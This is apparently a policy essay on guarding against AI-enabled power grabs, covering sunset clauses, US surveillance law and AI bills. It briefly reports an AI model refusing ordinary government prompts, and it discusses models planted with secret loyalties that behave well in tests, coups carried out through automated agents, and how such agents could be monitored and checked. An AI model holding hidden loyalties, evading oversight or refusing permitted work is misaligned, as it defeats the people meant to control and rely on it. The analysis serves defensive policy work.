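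Some measures reduce both dangers. Hadshar favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI, so that a legislature or court can check what the executive tells it. 80,000 Hours also suggests contracts that stop any one party from gaining too much influence, and data centres in democracies outside the United States. But Hadshar points out that software that helps citizens coordinate would also help people coordinate a coup.

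### Alarm and the scramble for power

80,000 Hours says that work on power concentration might backfire. Such work could give ambitious people ideas, provoke opposition from those who expect to gain from concentrated power, or start a scramble in which people try to seize power because they think others are about to.

A scramble for power can start even if nobody wants a dictatorship. Suppose a president believes that an AI company's chief executive may be planting secret loyalties in the company's AI systems. The president puts trusted allies in charge of the company's security. The chief executive sees the government taking control and decides to build in some protection while there is still time. Each now has evidence that the other is dangerous. Päts justified his emergency in much the same way, saying the veterans were about to strike first.

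Shared rules can break this cycle if each side can see that the other is obeying them. A president has less reason to act preemptively if they know that independent auditors have checked the company, as does an executive who knows that no president can command the company's models alone. 80,000 Hours also recommends using less hostile language and prioritising work on defences over detailed descriptions of how to seize power. However, legislators still need to know roughly what a defence is for in order to judge it.

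Public anger could be as dangerous as fear among leaders. *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire* (2026), an essay by Matthew Botvinick in the magazine *Le Grand Continent*, argues that anger at AI could bring to power people who would use AI for absolute domination. Botvinick welcomes the American public's new interest in AI safety and wants urgent federal legislation. But he thinks much of the debate has turned into attacks on symbols, such as data centres, and personal attacks on company leaders. In his account, the idea that a few corrupt oligarchs had taken the government from "real Americans" dominated the 2026 midterm campaign. He cites speeches by Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, at the same Washington event in September.

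For example, voters could elect a president who promises to break the AI oligarchs, and the legislature could grant the new president sweeping powers over their companies. The president would then have both the companies' technology and a mandate to use force against the people who built it. Venezuela's Hugo Chávez also came to office promising to take power from a corrupt elite.

Botvinick writes in a personal capacity, but he works at Anthropic as well as Yale, and Anthropic is one of the companies that people are angry with. Anger has also produced good laws. Congress would probably not have limited domestic spying in the 1970s without it, and an alliance as broad as Sanders and Bannon could supply the cross-party votes needed to limit a president's power. It matters whether the anger leads to rules for everyone who commands AI or gives one of them more power.

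### Two American powers in the making

The United States may soon face this choice. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*. A president can dismiss the director of national intelligence at any time. The most important open questions are whether the force will only advise companies and agencies or also direct them, whether it will have its own access to unreleased models, and how much it must tell Congress. A body that coordinates defences against rogue AI could be valuable, but if it had its own models and little outside scrutiny, it would come close to what Forethought calls exclusive access.

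Congress is considering whether to let the government block dangerous models. *Transformer*, a publication about AI policy, reported in early December that three proposals would give this power to a regulator in the Commerce Department. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably fire the head of that regulator. A president might then block a model because it helps people make weapons, or because its maker refuses to remove a rule against obeying unlawful orders. If the evidence is secret, outsiders might not be able to tell the two decisions apart.

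Whether a power to block AI models would serve the incumbent depends largely on whether a company could appeal to a court that sees the evidence, and whether the rules would cover the government's own models. If the government could stop private companies from releasing strong AI while its intelligence agencies built whatever they liked, the gap between the executive and everyone else would widen. But if no one can block a model, a company's leaders alone decide what is safe to release.

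### Limits and discretion

The cases suggest comparing the powers a rule would give the incumbent with the powers it would take away. A rule that only takes options away from everyone, including the incumbent, is safer than one that lets somebody choose whom to act against.

The measures in Loewenstein's survey differ in how easily a government could use them against its opponents. The Scandinavian bans on political uniforms were almost useless against an ordinary opposition party, which didn't need uniforms. Päts could use his emergency powers against anyone. Germany's party-ban clause falls in between, because the government chooses which party to accuse but judges decide whether to ban it.

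| AI safeguard | What the incumbent loses | What the incumbent gains |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent officials must approve domestic use of military AI | Sole command | Little, unless both are allies |
| Agencies must send Congress a record of who gave each order to an AI system | Secrecy | Nothing |
| Independent auditors check company and government models for secret loyalties | A chance to plant a loyalty | Some assurance that companies have no hidden veto |
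| A regulator may block any model it considers dangerous | Nothing | Influence over which companies can operate |

A legislator who supports the last measure can make it safer by adding limits, without having to predict who will be president. The law could list the dangers that justify a block, require the regulator to prove its case to a court, and apply the same rules to government models.

The test misses several problems. One is that the people who enforce limits have some discretion. Auditors who can choose which company to examine first could spend years on those that support the opposition. Choosing auditors by lot or examining every company on a fixed schedule would reduce that freedom, but the most suspicious cases would get somewhat less attention.

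The test also undervalues quick action by a defender. Ebert needed emergency power on the night of Hitler's putsch, and Spain's king needed his authority over the generals in 1981. A country will probably want someone with the power to order a defence. The German procedure suggests containing that power by not letting the person who declares an emergency decide whether one exists.

A rule that applies equally to everyone can still disadvantage one side. Hungary's ban on foreign campaign money applied to every party, but Orbán's party had little need for foreign money because it had the government's advertising budget and friendly broadcasters. A law that barred all political parties from using advanced AI could similarly favor the incumbent if ministries kept using it to promote the government.

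A limit also protects no one after the incumbent removes it. In the spring of 1932, the German government banned political uniforms by emergency decree. The next chancellor lifted the ban in less than two months. Limits are safer in a constitution, or in a statute that can't be changed without votes from the other party.

The test should also cover people outside government, because a rule that restrains only a president could leave a company's leaders free to act. For example, *The Enlightened Absolutists* points out that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces its constitution for Claude and can rewrite it at any time. The constitution is therefore a promise by the company's leaders, and it would bind them only if they needed someone else's agreement to change it.

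## Triggers, expiry dates and scheduled reviews

A legislature that fears both a power grab and the abuse of its own safeguards can write a rule now and set the conditions or dates on which it will start, end or be reviewed. A trigger brings a rule into force when a predefined condition is met, for example when a ministry first lets AI agents freeze bank accounts. A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless someone renews it. A scheduled review requires an institution to re-examine a measure at fixed intervals, though the measure usually stays in force if nobody acts. All three fit Collingridge's preference for decisions that people can correct, and Congress has decades of experience with sunsets and reviews.

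### The PATRIOT Act's expiry dates

Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. Members had little time to study it, and they set sixteen of its sections to expire at the end of 2005. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*, Congress made fourteen of them permanent in March 2006 and extended the other two to the end of 2009.

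One of the two let investigators keep wiretapping a target who changed phones. The other, Section 215, let the government demand "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or intelligence investigation. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) counts at least six extensions before June 2015 of these two powers and a related one from 2004. Three of those extensions came in 2010 and 2011, when the NSA was secretly using Section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The deadlines made Congress vote on renewal, but the public didn't know how the government was using Section 215.

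In 2013, Edward Snowden disclosed that the US government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Three surveillance powers, including the one used for this collection, expired on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress revived them with a ban on bulk collection. The expiry date gave reformers more leverage than they would have had against a permanent law, because their opponents needed a bill to pass, but reformers could not use that leverage until Snowden's leak exposed the program.

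The powers expired again on 15 March 2020, and Congress has not renewed them, though agencies could still use them in investigations begun before that date. *Government FISA Authorities Sunset With No Clear Path For Reauthorization* (2020), a law firm's newsletter, predicted that privacy advocates would now demand greater concessions before negotiating.

### Section 702 in 2026

Congress added Section 702 to the 1978 surveillance law in 2008. It lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025. They also collect the messages of Americans who are in touch with a target, and the FBI can search for these without a warrant.

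Renewal deadlines have brought some reform. In 2024 Congress extended Section 702 and wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures into law. The bureau's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The FBI already had those procedures, so the deadline accounts for only part of the decline.

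The next deadline was 20 April 2026. President Trump wanted an 18-month renewal, but the House rejected both that and a five-year version, and Congress extended the deadline to 30 April (Michigan Public, 2026). On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal that included prison terms for deliberate misuse. Republican hardliners had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, and the Senate would not take the bill up. Hours before the deadline, both chambers agreed to a 45-day extension (Michigan Public, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026).

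A compromise on renewing Section 702 seemed possible until early June, when Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte ran the federal housing finance agency and was known for using that post to attack people the president regarded as enemies. Even the Democrats closest to the intelligence agencies refused to renew the law while he was in line for the job. Several attempts to extend it failed, and it lapsed on 12 June (Michigan Public, *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, 2026).

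This is good evidence that a sunset can restrain an incumbent. Democrats were the minority in both chambers and could not have repealed a permanent law or stopped Trump from making an acting appointment, but they could withhold the votes that a divided majority needed.

The restraint was weaker in practice because the collection continued. The FISA court approves the programme's procedures for a year at a time, and reportedly did so in March. The law lets collection go on until that approval runs out, which the Brennan Center puts at 17 March 2027. Companies that refuse to hand over messages risk a fine of $250,000 a day. The Brennan Center had told members of Congress about this grace period so that warnings of surveillance stopping overnight would not frighten them into a renewal without reforms. But the grace period also let an administration that many members no longer trusted keep the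 power for nine more months, and a power grab could take much less time than that.

The executive may also try to get around an expiry date. Six days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairs asked the secretary of state to have the intelligence agencies draft, "if necessary", an executive order to fill the gap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

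After Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, supporters of the programme tried to renew it before the new Congress arrived. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported that Senator Mike Rounds wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the programme, said that "a very different 702" would emerge if Congress waited until the new year. When a power expires can therefore matter as much as whether it expires. An expiry date soon after an election encourages the outgoing legislature to decide first, and a large bill lets members renew the power without a separate vote on it.

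### Reviews that Congress did not hold

In 1973 a Senate committee co-chaired by Frank Church reported that the United States had been in a declared state of emergency for forty years. It found about 470 statutes that gave the president extra powers in an emergency. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

The US National Emergencies Act requires presidents to name the statutes they are relying on. An emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, and each chamber of Congress must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it. The original Act also let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and no presidential signature.

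The Supreme Court removed that last check in an immigration case. Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge let him stay. The House of Representatives overruled the judge under a law that allowed either chamber to do so. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Justice Byron White noted in dissent that nearly 200 statutes contained similar provisions. In 1985 Congress changed the National Emergencies Act so that ending an emergency requires a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

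The difference became clear in 2019, when Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed 59 to 41. Under the 1976 rules, those votes would have ended it, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The House fell 38 votes short of overriding him, and the emergency continued until he left office.

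These were the first votes of their kind. For more than forty years, Congress had ignored its own six-monthly reviews without consequence. The yearly expiry has not worked much better, because the president who gains power from an emergency also decides whether to renew it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. Rozenshtein counted more than 40 emergencies in force in late 2025.

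A majority can also suspend the deadline for a vote. The National Emergencies Act fast-tracks a resolution to end an emergency to a vote within a set number of days. In March 2025, House Republicans adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count toward this deadline for resolutions against the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico.

In 2019 Senator Mike Lee, a Republican, proposed a better design, under which emergencies would have ended after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue them. South Korea's failed amendment on martial law used the same idea with a limit of 48 hours. Both proposals would have required the president to persuade the legislature to extend the measures, while the current American rule leaves the legislature to end an emergency over the president's opposition.

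### If-then commitments

AI companies have used triggers in their own safety policies since 2023. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to add certain protections or hold a model back if the model reaches a certain capability. These commitments are appealing because people who disagree about whether a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, there is a growing consensus that regulators should make developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, which contain these commitments.

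The first difficulty is measuring what a model can do. Companies mostly test their own models, and a poor test can miss an ability that a determined user would find. Some bills avoid this problem by using computing power as a cruder measure. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require government testing for any developer whose systems cross a set threshold of computing power. Anyone with access to the records can check how much computing power a company used. But developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount, so each year stronger models fall below a fixed threshold.

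The risk of a power grab is especially hard to measure with capability tests. Examiners can test whether a model knows how to make a nerve agent, but the abilities that would help a plotter, such as planning, persuasion and writing software, are the ones that customers pay for. A better trigger would be based on the model's position, such as whether it controls weapons or how many officials it has replaced.

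Someone then has to declare that the condition has been met. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. Acting on an unconfirmed danger is a sound rule, but the company was free to choose otherwise. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If a company's leaders wanted to seize power, they would be the ones measuring the danger, declaring it and deciding what to do about it.

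The remaining weakness is that a trigger can be too slow. It works only if officials can measure the condition, declare it met and start the response before the danger arrives. Suppose AI agents become dangerous when they make 40% of a government's enforcement decisions, and their share grows by two percentage points a month. If officials measure the share every three months, take two months to certify the result and need another month to respond, the delay is up to six months, so the trigger must be set no higher than 28%. If the response instead takes 18 months to begin, the total delay is up to 23 months. The process would then have to start three months before the government deployed its first agent, so a trigger would have no advantage over a rule that applies at once.

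### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals for federal AI law, one of which includes an eighteen-month delay. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July 2026, and she has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. The three published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

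| Proposal | What starts the main duty | Who tests the model | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Being a frontier developer, with duties that rose with size in the July version | Independent verification organisations | Block a dangerous model, but set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR | Wanting to release an advanced model | Independent verification organisations | Refuse approval for the release |
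| SAFE AI | Wanting to deploy a model, inside or outside the company | Government evaluators working in the company | Block a model, set safety standards and limit how fast capabilities grow |

The second column matters most for secret loyalties. An executive could plant a loyalty in a model and use it inside the company for months without releasing it. A duty that starts at release would come too late, whereas SAFE would require a test before internal use. SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require meaningful human oversight of AI development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research, which would keep some human colleagues in a position to notice a plot.

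The bills' definitions can still miss a seizure of power. FRONTIER's July text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), defined a catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident, either death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. That definition would not cover a bloodless coup, which would cause neither kind of harm.

All three bills leave the decision to the Commerce Department, whose head the president can dismiss at will. FRONTIER and MONITOR have outside organisations do the measuring. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom supports this approach, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can, so the government should rely on a competitive market of verifiers. Competition might keep the verifiers up to date, but if the companies they examine can choose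 among them, it might also make them lenient, as it did the credit-rating agencies that approved bad mortgage securities before 2008.

Hashim and colleagues consider time the biggest problem with SAFE. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. A president's appointee would therefore have the bill's most discretionary power well before the tests and standards that might guide its use. The tests and standards should come first, or the power should at least come with a requirement that a court confirm each emergency order within days.

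MONITOR would start with more already in place, because it would largely turn the Trump administration's existing practice into law. Under all three bills, a new regulator would still have to hire staff and write rules. The White House can move faster. Its Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, though a president can withdraw such a demand just as quickly.

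### Why powers should expire and limits should last

How many allies an incumbent needs to keep a power depends on whether it lasts until repealed or expires unless renewed. If every member of Congress votes, a president can veto a repeal and needs only 34 senators to sustain the veto. To renew an expiring power, the same president needs 218 representatives and at least 50 senators, with the vice president breaking a tie.

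An expiry date on a presidential power weakens the incumbent, but an expiry date on a limit has the opposite effect. To escape a limit that lasts until repeal, a president has to win majorities in both chambers. If the limit has an expiry date, the president can veto its renewal and needs only 34 senators to sustain the veto.

The same holds if the legislature cannot meet. After a seizure of power, a permission that needs renewal expires, which gives soldiers and judges a clear reason to refuse orders that rely on it. A limit that needed renewal would also expire, and the new ruler could then truthfully say that no law forbade the government's actions.

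The English Bill of Rights of 1689 banned peacetime standing armies with no expiry date, but the Mutiny Act of the same year, which let officers court-martial soldiers for mutiny and desertion, ran for less than a year. Parliament kept renewing such Acts for short periods, so a king who stopped calling Parliament would lose the legal power to punish soldiers who disobeyed him. Britain still has to renew the legal basis of military discipline at least every five years.

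Legislators often combine a power and a limit in one law and give both the same expiry date. In June 2026, Congress let the surveillance power in Section 702 lapse. This repealed the whole part of the surveillance law that contained it, including a protection in Section 704 that required agencies to get a court order before targeting an American abroad. Before 2008, they had needed only the attorney general's approval.

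Some rules are hard to classify. A law that lets auditors into AI companies limits the executives and gives the auditors power. The legislature can make the companies' duty to submit to audits permanent and have the auditors' authority to order changes expire unless it is renewed. Limits also go out of date, as the 1887 law on counting electoral votes did, so permanent ones need scheduled reviews. If the legislature skips a review, it keeps an outdated limit, which is usually a smaller mistake than letting a sound one expire.

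Expiry dates can remove powers that are useful for defence. A country could lose its authority to shut down a dangerous AI system because legislators were fighting over something else, as the House and Senate did over digital currency. A short, automatic warning period before the expiry date would help, and Congress has shown it can restore an expired power in a day.

### A rule for AI agents with coercive powers

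Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose sunsets for the decision-making authority of AI systems. They regard some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, because the systems already make consequential decisions with little human involvement. They don't claim that the systems are persons, and they want checks and balances among all four actors. For power grabs, however, the danger comes mainly from whoever commands the system, so an expiry date should attach to a ministry's permission to automate a task. If it attached to a particular model, the ministry could restart the expiry period by installing a new one.

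In the earlier example of a government with 10,000 officials, the legislature wants AI agents to speed up routine work but worries about coercive powers, meaning the power to detain people, seize property, freeze accounts or use force. The numbers below are choices that a real legislature would have to test.

The law would first permanently bar any agent from using a coercive power against a legislator, judge, election official or journalist without a court's approval. This limit would apply from the first day, because we already know enough about AI to see why it matters. The legislature would review it every five years, and it would stay in force if a review never took place.

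The duties apply once agents make 5% of the coercive decisions in any single office in a month. The threshold applies to each office separately because a 5% threshold for the whole government would allow one unit of 500 posts to consist entirely of agents, and a president who wanted an unlawful order carried out would send it there. For weapons, the duties apply as soon as an agent controls one. Officials who approve whatever the software recommends should not count as human decision-makers. To check whether officials are doing this, examiners would slip fictitious unlawful cases into the queue. If an office's staff approved more than a tenth of them, all the office's automated recommendations would count as agents' decisions.

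Once the trigger is met, three duties begin. An official from a different department must approve each coercive action. Outside testers must give the agents unlawful orders in exercises and publish how many the agents carried out. The government must also keep enough trained people to take the work back. If every five officials can train one recruit a year, the staff can grow by 44% in two years, so the government would need to keep about 7,000 of its 10,000 officials to restore full strength in that time. Keeping that many would give up much of the saving from automation. It would be cheaper to apply this minimum only to officials with coercive powers and pay former officials to stay on a reserve list.

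The legislature's audit office would take the measurements. It should not depend on the agents' own records, which a plotter could falsify. Banks can report how many accounts the government told them to freeze, and prisons can report how many people arrived. The office would compare these figures with the decisions human officials signed.

A panel of three judges, drawn by lot, would certify the result. Letting the audit office certify it would be simpler but would probably be unconstitutional in the United States. In 1985 Congress passed a law under which the Comptroller General's calculations triggered automatic spending cuts, and the Supreme Court struck down that mechanism a year later in *Bowsher v. Synar*. Congress could remove the Comptroller General, so it could not give that official the power to execute a law. There is a precedent for using judges, who already approve the yearly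 certifications under Section 702.

The panel might never answer, because it lacks members or money or because someone has threatened it. The federal board that hears civil servants' appeals, for example, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 until March 2022. Under this rule, the duties begin automatically if the panel has not certified within 60 days that the office remains below the threshold. An incumbent who wants to avoid the duties therefore needs a working panel, whereas they would gain by leaving its seats empty if silence meant that the threshold had not been reached.

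With monthly counts, the duties would start at most three months after an office crossed the threshold. If the agents' share grew by two percentage points a month, it would be about 11% by then. Even at ten points a month it would be about 35%.

The permission to use agents for coercive tasks would expire every two years, on 31 March of the year after a legislative election. Two years is also the US Constitution's limit on army funding. The date gives newly elected members three months to decide. The outgoing legislature could renew the permission early by changing the law, but would have to do so openly. Renewal would need a separate vote, outside any budget or defence bill. If the permission expired, the agents would have 30 days to hand over their cases. During that time they could release people and unfreeze accounts but could not start new actions. This would prevent the old power from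 continuing for nine months, as it did under Section 702.

Suppose the president's tax office lets AI agents freeze accounts, and in May they reach 8% of decisions. Banks report the freezes, and the audit office notices that human officials signed too few of them. The president's allies delay the judges' appointments, but the duties still begin by August, and an official from the justice ministry has to approve each freeze. If several of the accounts belong to opposition donors, that official can refuse or tell a reporter. A majority in one chamber of the legislature can then let the permission expire the following March.

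The rule would not stop a president whose party controlled both chambers and wanted to help, because the party's members could renew the permission and repeal the limits. It also would not stop someone who could seize power within the three months it takes to respond, or a company executive whose secretly loyal agents behaved well in every exercise.

A president might also ignore the expiry date. When human officials carry out the orders, the law depends on each of them deciding to stop. If AI agents carry them out, the legislature could require that their access to bank and prison systems depend on a digital key that stops working on 31 March, and that the president and the judges' panel each hold half of the next one. The banks' computers would then reject the agents' orders even if no official had the courage to refuse them. The president's engineers might find a way to bypass this check,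 so the banks would need to control it themselves.

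## Safeguards worth having even if the threat never comes

The rule for AI agents with coercive powers would cost a government money every year, and if nobody ever tried to misuse the agents, much of that money would be wasted. Some other safeguards would be worth having even then. In climate policy, economists call such measures "no-regret". Insulating a house, for example, saves fuel whether or not the climate warms. Legislators who think a power grab is very unlikely can vote for no-regret measures alongside colleagues who think it is likely.

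### What counts as no-regret

A safeguard is a no-regret measure if its other benefits cover its cost even if the threat never appears. In the earlier decision model the cost is *C* + *qA*, the direct cost plus the expected loss from abuse of the safeguard. If *B* is the value of the other benefits, the safeguard is no-regret when *B* is at least as large as *C* + *qA*. Including *B* also changes the threshold, the lowest chance of a seizure at which the safeguard is worth adopting:

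*p*∗ = (*C* + *qA* − *B*) / (*rL*)

For a no-regret measure the threshold is zero or less, so nobody needs to estimate *p*.

A measure passes this test if its other benefits at least equal its cost, however small or large that cost is. Suppose a safeguard costs 0.1 units, has no other use, and removes 1% of the risk of a seizure that would do 1,000 units of harm. It is worth adopting only if the chance of a seizure is above 1%. A safeguard that costs 20 units and saves 25 elsewhere is worth adopting even if that chance is zero. In the earlier example, compulsory audits for secret loyalties had a threshold of 1.75%. If the audits also produced 1.5 units of benefit by catching foreign back doors, the threshold would fall to 1%. They would become a no-regret measure only if that benefit reached 3.5 units.

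The test does not include *r*, the share of the risk that a measure removes, so a no-regret measure may do nothing to stop a power grab. A measure is more likely to help if it limits the incumbent rather than giving the incumbent more discretion, if a leader cannot remove it without someone else's consent, and if it works before people are sure that the danger is real.

A measure whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks may still go unadopted, often because the people who would have to adopt it are not the ones who would benefit. A law that protects whistleblowers, for example, saves taxpayers money but embarrasses the ministers who decide which bills to support.

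### Government AI that obeys the law

Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone break it, including by taking part in a coup. Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors develop the idea in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law. They think it is no longer necessary to translate a few legal rules into computer code, as earlier scholars had imagined, because current models can read a statute and reason about it. They also want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, much as it does on companies.

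Government agencies already have to obey the law, so an AI agent that breaks it wrongs citizens and leaves the agency with refunds and lawsuits. Software that checked each debt claim against the statute might have stopped Australia's Robodebt scheme early.

The main drawback is unwanted refusals. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An agent that refuses too readily delays useful work and gives officials a reason to ask for one that never refuses.

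Law-following AI is weakest when the law is in dispute, which is likely in a constitutional crisis. Forethought concedes that it isn't clear how AI systems should interpret the law when different parties make contradictory claims. If the agents accept the reading of the president's lawyers, requiring them to follow the law adds little protection. If they rely on their own reading, the company that trained them has in effect decided the question. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should reform the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law, so that it cannot use biased opinions to approve harmful uses of AI. They also ask whether developers could build government agents to comply automatically with court orders. Deferring to courts seems the best answer available, because judges sit outside the president's chain of command.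 But this helps only after a court has ruled, and AI agents may act fast enough to finish before then.

A related rule would stop government AI from serving a political party. In the United States, the Hatch Act of 1939 already bars most federal employees from using their official authority to influence an election. Extending it to AI agents would cost little, and citizens would benefit from equal treatment whoever was in office. But governments have to explain their policies, and a good explanation of a popular policy helps the party in power. Forethought goes further, saying that government use of AI should not consolidate the power of ruling officials. That would be hard to enforce, since almost any success strengthens those officials to some extent. A ban on campaign work and on treating citizens differently according to their party would be easier to apply.

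Outsiders can check whether agencies follow these rules only if they can see the AI systems' instructions. Forethought wants several independent groups, including legislators from every major party, to receive the full instructions for AI systems in high-stakes roles, and the public to receive a redacted version. In its scenario of an automated army, engineers never decided whether the robots should put the law or the president first. A legislator who had read the instructions could have noticed the omission before deployment.

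Publishing the instructions given to government AI agents has everyday uses too. If an agent rejected someone's permit application, the applicant could check which rule it applied. But agencies would have to spend time on redactions, and tax cheats might learn what triggers an audit. The best objection is that written instructions don't prove how a model behaves, and nobody would write a secret loyalty into them. Forethought therefore also wants developers to publish how closely their models follow the instructions. A president could still hide the instructions by classifying them, so the law should guarantee Congress a full copy.

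O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that government agents might act online without revealing whom they work for. If one of them hacked a rival politician, published instructions would not help the victim work out who was responsible.

### Checks inside AI companies

Forethought thinks independent auditors looking for secret loyalties need to examine how a company built a model as well as how the model behaves. The same examination might find a foreign spy's back door or a fault the developer introduced by accident, and any bank or hospital using the model would want to know about either.

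Audits expose trade secrets and delay releases. A ministry might also trust a clean audit too much. Forethought says that researchers still need better ways to detect secret loyalties, so for now a clean audit is weak evidence that a model has none. Even if the threat never comes, there is a stronger case for funding that research than for making audits compulsory, because every developer would benefit from understanding hidden behavior in models.

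Forethought also argues that an AI company's security must protect against its own senior executives, whom it considers the most significant threat. The aim is to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly altering a model or using a version without its safeguards. Banks follow the same principle when they require two people to approve a large payment. These protections would be valuable even if no executive ever tried to seize power, since a thief who stole the chief executive's password could do much less with it. They would also protect an honest executive from false accusations.

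Forethought admits that many of these security measures could reduce productivity or create legal risk, and wants researchers to look for efficient versions that companies will keep under pressure. A more serious weakness is that the people who enforce them report to the executives whom the measures restrain, so a chief executive may be able to replace the head of security. The measures would last longer if changing them required the consent of an independent board or an outside body.

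Neither audits of companies nor stronger company security would limit a president, so audits should cover government models as well.

### Dividing control of military AI

Forethought wants armed forces to use AI from several independent developers, so that one company's hidden loyalty cannot spread through the whole military. Buying from several suppliers also keeps prices down and lets the military keep working if one supplier fails. But the military then has to test each system separately and make them all work together.

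Dividing the contracts gives little protection by itself. If five companies each supplied a fifth of the systems, one disloyal supplier would have 20% of them, twice the share Davidson thought might be enough for a plotter. Adding suppliers also raises the chance that at least one is disloyal. If each of the five had an independent 2% chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one was would be about 9.6%. The benefit comes from the other four companies' systems. Forethought suggests that systems from different developers could monitor each other, which would be impossible if one developer were far ahead of the rest.

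A cap on command would guard against leaders misusing military AI by preventing any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought would either send orders through several officials in the normal hierarchy or require several senior officers to approve them, possibly with a veto for judges. The United States already forbids anyone to handle a nuclear weapon alone, mostly to prevent accidents and unauthorised use, although the president alone can order a launch. A cap on command of AI systems would similarly limit the damage from a hacked account or a reckless commander.

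The approval requirement would also slow the army down, which could be disastrous under attack. Limiting it to operations inside the country would avoid most of that risk. Deciding how many systems are too many is harder. Some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so a cap low enough to prevent a coup might be too low for ordinary military work. In the United States, a president could also argue that a cap violates the constitutional role of commander-in-chief. Congress would reply that the Constitution lets it make rules for the armed forces, and that it has restricted the army's role in domestic law enforcement since 1878. Courts would have to settle the question, preferably before the army had automated much of its force.

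### Protecting people who speak up

Whistleblower protection is the clearest no-regret measure. In the 2024 financial year, the US government recovered more than $2.4 billion through lawsuits that whistleblowers filed under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the government. Forethought wants secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation for people who work on AI, as a last resort if other kinds of transparency fail. People could use the same channels to report fraud, faulty products and ignored safety problems.

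Investigators would waste some time on mistaken or malicious complaints, and an employee might reveal a real secret. The law can reduce the risk of such leaks by letting people with classified information report it to cleared members of Congress. A president would find it hard to remove a statute alone but can weaken its enforcement, as Trump did by dismissing the special counsel who protected federal whistleblowers. A right to go directly to court would make employees less dependent on the special counsel.

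Automation is a bigger problem for this safeguard, because a law that protects employees does little once AI systems have replaced them. O'Keefe and colleagues expect government AI systems not to report abuses by default, because developers will build them to keep secrets. They ask whether some systems could automatically alert Congress, and Forethought proposes that AI systems alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. Such alerts would be valuable if they were reliable, but a system may misread a lawful order, and an enemy could feed it false evidence to start a scandal. Governments should test these systems in exercises before relying on them, and keep some human officials in sensitive offices until the systems have proven reliable.

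### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

Forethought considers contracts a particularly promising safeguard because they are relatively easy to arrange and can give both the company and the government some power to refuse. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested that idea.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

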